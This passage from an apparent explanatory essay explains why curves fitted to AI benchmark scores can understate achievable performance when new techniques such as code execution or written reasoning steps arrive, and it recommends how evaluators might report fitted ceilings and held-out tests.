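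The choice of steps also matters, because a decomposition whose first step copies the input leaves the whole problem for the second. *Unveiling the Statistical Foundations of Chain-of-Thought Prompting Methods* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares prompts with and without worked steps, assuming that the model's training data had the same step-by-step structure. Prompts with steps do at least as well on average, but can do worse on a particular task if the steps contain too little useful information.

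### Multiplying long numbers

Multiplication shows how a limit in training can look like a limit in the model. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) reports that ChatGPT and GPT-4 correctly multiplied two three-digit numbers only 55% and 59% of the time, respectively. After fine-tuning on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, GPT-3 was almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had been trained on, but its accuracy dropped sharply on larger ones. Training on fully worked solutions gave the same pattern.

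They also tried training for much longer, since models sometimes discover a general rule long after they have memorised their examples. They trained on the question-and-answer data 60 times, which cost $50,000, and on the worked solutions 40 times, which cost $40,000. Accuracy on larger problems did not improve.

GPT-3 seems to have learned shortcuts for multiplication. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so a model can get it right without doing the rest of the calculation. On products of four-digit and two-digit numbers, a size outside the training data, 82% of the correct final answers came with at least one mistake in the working. This suggests the model had memorised some answers and wasn't always using the steps it wrote.

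Dziri and colleagues suggested that transformers might have fundamental weaknesses in tasks with many dependent steps. They supported this with a proof about accumulating errors. Suppose a model makes a mistake on a share e of its steps and, once it is wrong, gets back to a correct value with a chance of at most r per step. On very long problems, its accuracy can't stay above

r / (r + e)

If e is 1%, the limit is about 9% when r is 0.1% and about 91% when r is 10%. Dziri and colleagues assumed that r is much smaller than e, which is reasonable for a model that never checks its work. A method that finds and corrects mistakes raises r, and a method that prevents them lowers e, so the limit from this proof depends heavily on how people use the model. For example, Meyerson and colleagues multiplied five-digit numbers with a small model by using voting, which lowers e.

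Better training also helped. Yuntian Deng and others developed a method that starts with written steps and gradually removes them until the model gives the answer directly. A small GPT-2 model trained this way could multiply longer numbers than one trained only on questions and answers. They note that models like this still have the limits of a single pass. But Dziri and colleagues had already acknowledged that transformers can in theory express solutions to all their tasks, including multiplication. The 2023 failures were therefore good evidence about how people had trained and prompted those models, but much weaker evidence about transformers in general.

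### Tasks that need several levels of skill

A plateau can also end without a change of method. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (Nayak and Varshney, 2024) describes a simplified model of learning in which scores rise, level off and rise again as a language model and its training data grow.

In their account, a language model learns concepts from text and builds skills from the concepts. Skills come in levels, and an advanced skill requires simpler ones. Two skills become linked when their concepts are combined often enough in the training data. The model can also combine skills through a chain of links, so if A is linked to B and B to C, it can use A and C together.

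At first there are few links, and the skills form many small groups. Once each skill has more than one link on average, a single large group appears. If d is the average number of links per skill, the share g of skills in that group satisfies

g = 1 − e^(−d·g)

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. If a task needs five skills from one level, the probability that all five belong to the large group is g⁵, and in that case the task is certain to be within reach.

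| Average links per skill (d) | Share of skills in the large group (g) | Chance that all five are in it (g⁵) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or fewer | 0% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 58% | 7% |
| 2 | 80% | 32% |
| 3 | 94% | 74% |
| 5 | 99% | 97% |

The score on such a task therefore stays flat for a long time, then rises steeply. The rise comes later for advanced skills because they need more practice and depend on simpler ones. On a test that mixes questions from different levels, the score rises steeply several times.

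Nayak and Varshney illustrate this with an example that has 100 levels of skill, in which 40% of the questions need skills around level 20, 40% around level 60, and 20% around level 95. As the language model grows, its score climbs to about 40% and levels off until the skills around level 60 become available. It then climbs to about 80% and levels off again before the final rise. A forecaster who had seen only the first rise could easily mistake 40% for the ceiling, although more of the same training would eventually double the score.

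This shows that such plateaus are possible, but not that they explain any particular benchmark. Nayak and Varshney chose the mix of levels themselves, and nobody can reliably measure it for a real test. They say a plateau indicates that another rise is possible. But if no harder group of questions is within reach, the score will stay flat, and the curve up to that point could look the same either way.

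None of these results proves that a better method exists for a given task. The proofs about written steps explain a technique that people were already using, and they cover problems with exact mathematical definitions. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a transformer with no limit on its written steps can imitate any computer program. So expressive power alone doesn't rule out a perfect score on a benchmark such as FrontierMath, if the benchmark's answers are correct and a program could find them. But the theory doesn't show how to train a model to reach that score, or whether the number of steps would be practical.

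## Why saturating curves miss a change of method

For most benchmarks, no one has proved how high scores can go, so forecasters estimate the ceiling by fitting a curve to past scores. Until gains begin to slow, curves with very different ceilings fit the scores about equally well. Once gains have slowed, the fit may estimate the ceiling closely, but only for the techniques that produced those scores.

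### Before the bend

Suppose the best score on a test rises from 2% to 12% in four years. Here are two logistic curves, with t in years:

Curve A: score = 40 / (1 + 19e^(−0.524t))

Curve B: score = 100 / (1 + 49e^(−0.475t))

Curve A levels off at 40% and curve B at 100%.

| Year | Curve A (ceiling 40%) | Curve B (ceiling 100%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 8.1 | 7.8 |
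| 4 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 5 | 16.8 | 18.0 |
| 6 | 22.0 | 26.1 |
| 8 | 31.1 | 47.7 |
| 12 | 38.6 | 85.9 |

For the first four years the curves are never more than 0.3 points apart. On a test with 500 questions, a score of 8% has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so nobody could tell from those scores which curve was right. The gap doesn't clearly exceed the noise until year 6, when curve A is already past its midpoint.

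Early on, the 1 in the formula's denominator is small beside the other term, so the score is close to (L/a) × e^(kt), where L is the ceiling, a is the number in front of the exponential and k is the growth rate. The ratio L/a is 40/19, or 2.1, for curve A and 100/49, or 2.0, for curve B. Early scores determine L/a and k fairly well, but the only sign of L itself is a slight slowing of growth, and a small change in k can have nearly the same effect.

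The same problem affects curves of score against effort, because the saturating function fitted to EdgeBench is a logistic curve in the logarithm of effort. When b is 1 and effort E is far below m, the score is approximately (L/m) × E, so doubling both m and the ceiling L barely changes the early scores.

Even an exponential, which has no ceiling, can closely fit a logistic curve up to its midpoint. *Distinguishing logistic curves* compares the two over that range, using the exponential 0.51e^(0.69x). They differ by less than 0.02 throughout, on a scale where the logistic's ceiling is 1.

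Statisticians call a parameter identifiable if enough data of a given kind would determine it. In biology, the equivalent of L is the largest size a population or tumour can reach. *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* (2022) uses simulated growth data and finds that measurements from the first 5 days can't identify the maximum size. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) describes a milder case, in which data from the early and middle parts of logistic growth identify the maximum in principle, but with an extremely wide confidence region. The two cases differ little in practice for a forecaster.

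Collecting more early data is an inefficient way to improve the fit. Cook found in *Trying to fit a logistic curve* that a fit to points from before the midpoint may fail completely or give very wide error estimates, and that a few points spread along the whole curve are better than many at one end. A forecaster who fits scores over time has to wait for later points, but an evaluator who plots score against effort can often get them by running tests at higher effort.

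*Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* gives a rule of thumb for the uncertainty of a fitted ceiling, based on about 35,000 fits to simulated data. If the data cover at least half of the S-curve's range and each point is accurate to better than 10%, the ceiling will be uncertain by less than 20%, with 90% confidence. For an estimated ceiling of 50%, that means a range of 40% to 60%. The rule assumes that the data come from a single S-curve, and a forecaster usually doesn't know whether they cover half of its range. The sigmoid that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's time horizons was fragile for this reason, since one more model would have moved its ceiling.

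### After the bend

In the next example, which uses invented numbers, the curve has clearly bent. A model takes a programming test with budgets from 1,000 to 64,000 tokens per problem. With the first technique, it reasons for as long as the budget allows and then writes its program. With the second, it can also run the program, read the errors and try again.

| Tokens per problem | First technique | Second technique |
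|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10.5% | 5.8% |
| 2,000 | 16.0% | 11.9% |
| 4,000 | 25.9% | 19.6% |
| 8,000 | 32.6% | 32.4% |
| 16,000 | 40.3% | 45.1% |
| 32,000 | 45.2% | 58.6% |
| 64,000 | 46.4% | 67.0% |

An evaluator who has only the first technique's scores fits score = L / (1 + (m/E)^b) to them, with all three parameters free. The best fit has L at about 50%, with a 95% interval from 46% to 54%. The curve passes within a point of every score, and the last doubling of the budget added only 1.2 points. With the second technique, the same model scores 58.6% at 32,000 tokens and 67.0% at 64,000, even though the first fit is good by the usual standards and would seem to justify reporting that the model can't get much above 54%.

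The statistics contain no mistake. The fit assumes that

measured score = L / (1 + (m/E)^b) + random error

and the interval covers the values of L that are compatible with the scores once the random error is taken into account. It describes how far the estimate might move if somebody repeated the same experiment. The equation has no symbol for the technique, so no calculation based on it can allow for a different one.

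More data of the same kind makes the problem harder to see. The width of the interval shrinks roughly inversely with the square root of the number of measurements, so repeating the whole experiment ten times would narrow it to about 49% to 51%. That is a better estimate of where the first technique levels off, but it is no more reliable as a forecast of what the model can do. A reader might well trust the forecast more because the interval is narrow.

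Similarly, in training runs by Khatri and colleagues, more precise arithmetic raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, although they had put the error margin at only 0.02.

NIST, the American standards institute, distinguishes between a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark and its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The two need different uncertainty intervals, even when they are estimated from the same answers. An evaluator who wants an interval to cover questions outside the test has to include the variation between questions in the statistical model. Covering new techniques would also require a term for the variation between techniques, which is harder to estimate because an evaluator may have hundreds of questions but only two or three techniques.

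### Curves that can bend more than once

One response is to use a more flexible curve. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, start from the power law, in which each doubling of model size, data or compute multiplies the error by the same factor. On a graph with logarithmic axes a power law is a straight line. A broken neural scaling law joins several such lines with smooth bends, which they call breaks. With one break it is

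y = a + b × x^(−c0) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c1 × f)

- y is the measure of performance, often an error rate, and x is the quantity that grows, such as the number of training examples.
- a is the limit that y approaches as x grows forever, and b sets the height of the curve.
- c0 is the steepness of the first line, and c1 is how much the steepness changes at the break.
- d is the value of x where the break happens, and f is its sharpness, with smaller values giving a sharper bend.

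Each further break adds another bracket with its own c, d and f. When x is far below d, the bracket is close to 1, so it has almost no effect. When x is far above d, the bracket is close to (x/d)^(−c1), so the error falls with a steepness of c0 + c1.

The sharpness of the break determines how much warning there is. The table compares a sharp break (f = 0.1) with a gradual one (f = 1) for an error rate that starts at 90%, with a = 0, c0 = 0, c1 = 1 and the break at 1,000 training examples.

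| Training examples | Sharp break | Gradual break |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90.0% | 81.8% |
| 500 | 90.0% | 60.0% |
| 800 | 89.1% | 50.0% |
| 1,000 | 84.0% | 45.0% |
| 2,000 | 45.0% | 30.0% |
| 4,000 | 22.5% | 18.0% |

A researcher who stopped at 500 examples would see early signs of the gradual break. With the sharp break, the error would still round to 90.0% and look like a perfect plateau, although four times as many examples would have halved it.

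Caballero and colleagues fitted their curve and four simpler ones to smaller runs, then used each to predict larger runs. Theirs predicted best on 69% of the image tasks and 75% of the language tasks. In one case they report accurate predictions for scales over 100,000 times larger than any in the fit. These tests are more convincing than a close fit, because a curve with enough breaks can fit almost any smooth set of points.

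In nearly all these cases, however, the points used to fit the curve already included some near a break. To see what happens without such points, Caballero and colleagues trained small transformers to add four-digit numbers, with training sets of 144 to 1,008 examples and over 1,000 runs at each size. The break came at around 415 examples, but they could predict the rest of the curve only if the fit included runs with at least 720 examples.

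Noise explains part of the gap between 415 and 720. When they replaced the real results with a noise-free simulation, they still needed points up to at least 415, so even perfect measurements were of no use if they stopped well before the break. They conclude that there is currently no way to predict the curve after another break if that break is sharp enough and lies far enough beyond the data.

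Choosing the number of breaks by a statistical test doesn't solve this. The usual method, cross-validation, holds back some of the data points and picks the number of breaks that best predicts them, so it can only detect breaks that already affect the data. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) uses a Bayesian method that gives a range of possible continuations instead of a single curve. That range could include later breaks, but their likely number and size would have to come from assumptions the designers made in advance.

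A new technique also differs from a break in that scaling up the old method doesn't produce it. Anyone who kept adding data would have reached the break at 415 examples. In the programming example, an evaluator could raise the first technique's budget to a billion tokens and never reach the second technique's scores, because somebody has to build the tool that runs the programs.

An isolated break from a trend and the start of a new, faster trend can look the same on a graph of scores over time. In May 2026 AISI found Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 far above the trend it had fitted to cyber time horizons, and it couldn't tell which of the two it was seeing.

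### A term for techniques nobody has tried

A forecaster can't predict what the next technique will be but can still allow for one. The simplest way is to treat new techniques like calls to a telephone exchange, which arrive at random at some average rate. If r is the number of techniques per year, the chance of at least one in t years is

1 − e^(−rt)

If r = 0.75, or three techniques in four years, the chance of a new technique on any one day is about 0.75/365, or 0.2%. For a forecast half a year ahead, the chance of no new technique in those 182 days is about 69%, so the chance of at least one is 31%. That chance rises to 53% over a full year and 78% over two.

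The rate of 0.75 is an illustration. Nobody has a reliable count of techniques that raised a ceiling, and people would disagree about, for example, whether written steps and majority voting are one technique or two. But the rate is enough to show how much the missing term matters.

In the programming test example, suppose a new technique, if one arrives, is equally likely to bring a ceiling anywhere between 50% and 90%. The chance that the ceiling in half a year is above 54% is then about 30%, compared with 2.5% under the fitted interval. The upper end of a 95% interval rises from 54% to about 87%, and ten times as much data from the first technique would not lower it.

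The upper end of 87% depends much more on the guessed size of the improvement than on the chance of a new technique. If that chance were 14% instead of 31%, the upper end would still be 83%. If the new ceiling could be at most 70%, the upper end would fall to 68%. A forecaster who uses this method should therefore take more care estimating how much techniques tend to add than how often they come.

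The formula also rests on assumptions that may be false.

Three techniques in four years are too few to estimate the underlying rate precisely. The 95% interval runs from about 0.15 to 2.2 per year, which puts the chance of at least one new technique in the next six months anywhere from 7% to 67%.

The 31% figure assumes **a constant rate**, but techniques may come faster as more people, or AI systems, look for them, and slower once the easy ones are gone. If the rate doubled steadily from 0.75 to 1.5 a year over the half-year, the chance would rise to 43%. Three techniques in four years are too few to show whether the rate is changing. Even with a constant rate, all three would fall in the same half of that period one time in four.

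Not knowing the rate matters more in long forecasts. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 0.25 or 1.25 new techniques a year, which averages 0.75. The chance of at least one new technique within six months is then 29%, close to the original 31%. Over two years the chance is 66% instead of 78%, because at the lower rate two years are quite likely to pass without a new technique.

**Relevance to the task.** A new technique may not improve results on the test being forecast. Prompting PaLM to write out its steps helped far more with arithmetic than with commonsense questions. If only a share q of new techniques would raise the ceiling on this task, the formula becomes 1 − e^(−qrt). With q at 0.4, the chance that such a technique appears within six months falls to 14%. A forecaster who estimates q from published successes will probably set it too high, because researchers seldom publish failures.

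**The formula counts only new techniques.** It gives a chance of zero at t = 0, as though evaluators had already tried every existing technique, which they often haven't. If there is a 30% chance that some known but untried technique would beat the ceiling, the chance for the next six months rises from 14% to 40%. Evaluators can immediately reduce this part of the uncertainty, unlike the rest, by trying those techniques.

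The result rests on so many guesses that it is too rough to use as a precise probability. Leaving the term out would still be worse, because that amounts to setting r to zero, which few people who follow the field would defend for a two-year forecast.

### What a fitted ceiling is still good for

This isn't a reason to stop fitting saturating curves. People who instead look at a flat stretch and guess where it ends make the same assumption, with less calculation to support their guess.

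The curves predict well when the set-up doesn't change. In the programming example, the fit implies that doubling the budget again, to 128,000 tokens, would add less than 2 points, so an evaluator could reasonably spend the money on a different technique. Fitting a curve to each technique also helps in choosing between them. The first technique does better below 8,000 tokens, so an evaluator who compared them only at 4,000 tokens would have discarded the second, which has the higher ceiling.

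A good curve, with an interval around its predictions, also makes it much easier to tell when a score is surprising. If a new score lands 10 points above the curve when the evaluator believes nothing has changed, something has changed, perhaps the model version, a tool or a leak of the answers into the training data.

Some models of self-improving AI have the opposite fault to saturating curves and predict infinite capability at a finite date. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) doubts that anyone working on these models believes this will happen. He thinks such a model can still succeed if it fits a substantial part of the path better than equally simple alternatives do, because a model may have "a finite domain of applicability". A predicted ceiling likewise applies only to a particular set of techniques and range of budgets, and readers can respect those limits only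 if the evaluator states them.

### Reporting a fitted ceiling

Much of the AI Security Institute's guidance on elicitation applies to curve fitting, though the guidance doesn't cover that topic. The institute advises researchers to set a baseline, run a pilot study, fix egregious failures, try every prompting technique that might help, and report both positive and negative results. It also says that elicitation can improve performance as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. So if a ceiling is published without the techniques used, readers can't tell whether the model was elicited well or could perform far better with better elicitation.

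A useful report of a fitted ceiling would include at least the following.

- **The techniques covered.** This means the prompts, tools, scaffold and training behind the scores in the fit, together with the ones that the evaluators tried and dropped. A technique that failed is evidence about the ceiling, and leaving it out makes the search look narrower than it was.
- **The budget range.** The report should give the lowest and highest effort in the data, and how close the highest measured score came to the ceiling. In the programming example, the range is 1,000 to 64,000 tokens and the last score is 93% of the fitted L. If many runs hit the limit, the report should say so, because AISI points out that a cap cuts off the longest tasks first.
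- **What the interval includes.** "Sampling error only" is three words long and would prevent a good deal of misunderstanding.
- **A test on a held-out technique.** The evaluator fits the ceiling without one technique's scores and then checks whether that technique exceeds it.

The range of token budgets to test differs between subjects. According to The Decoder's *UK AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*, success rates on software tasks rose by about 25% when the budget went from 1 million to 10 million tokens, while some security tasks needed larger budgets. A ceiling estimated only from budgets below 1 million tokens would have missed those gains.

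The held-out test, which holds back a whole technique, is the least familiar item on the list. Researchers who check a curve usually hold back its last few points, as Khatri and colleagues did when they predicted the second half of a long training run. That shows whether the curve still fits when the same method is given more effort. Most readers want to know whether the ceiling holds when the method changes, and holding back a technique tests that. In the programming example, the first technique's curve would pass the usual test but fail this one by 13 points.

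For a fair test, the evaluator should choose the held-out technique before looking at the fit. The technique should be substantially different from the others, because a slightly reworded prompt would almost certainly stay below the ceiling and so wouldn't test it. It also needs as much tuning as the others had, on problems that aren't used for the final score.

Ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, including Britain, the United States and the European Union, agreed on the guide *Best Practice* (2026). It calls the failure to separate these problems one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests using 2 to 5 problems for exploration, 70% to 80% of the set for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final score.

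Splitting a test makes the final score less precise. On a test with 100 problems, a score near 50% has a standard error of 5 points, but on the 25 problems left for the final score, the standard error is 10 points. A ceiling fitted to such scores will have a wide interval. The guide presents its percentages as a rule of thumb and says that the number of problems in each part matters more. It leaves open whether a less thorough version that uses fewer resources counts as good practice, and it doesn't cover agents in detail, though many of the largest gains from scaffolds have come from them.

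Passing the test once is weak evidence that a ceiling will hold. If five held-out techniques all stay below it, up to 45% of comparable techniques might still exceed it, at 95% confidence. With twenty held-out techniques, that upper limit falls to 14%. The test can show that a ceiling is too low but not that it will last, because every held-out technique has already been invented.

AISI thinks elicitation experiments might also help with forecasting, since what a model can do today with a lot of effort may indicate what later models will do with little. If so, an evaluator could record how far each held-out technique exceeded the earlier ceiling and use those margins instead of guessing that a new ceiling is equally likely to be anywhere between 50% and 90%.

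A full report on the programming test could be as short as this: "When the model couldn't run its code and had 1,000 to 64,000 tokens per problem, its score approached about 50% (95% interval 46% to 54%, sampling error only). When it could run its code, which we left out of the fit, it scored 67% at 64,000 tokens and was still improving."
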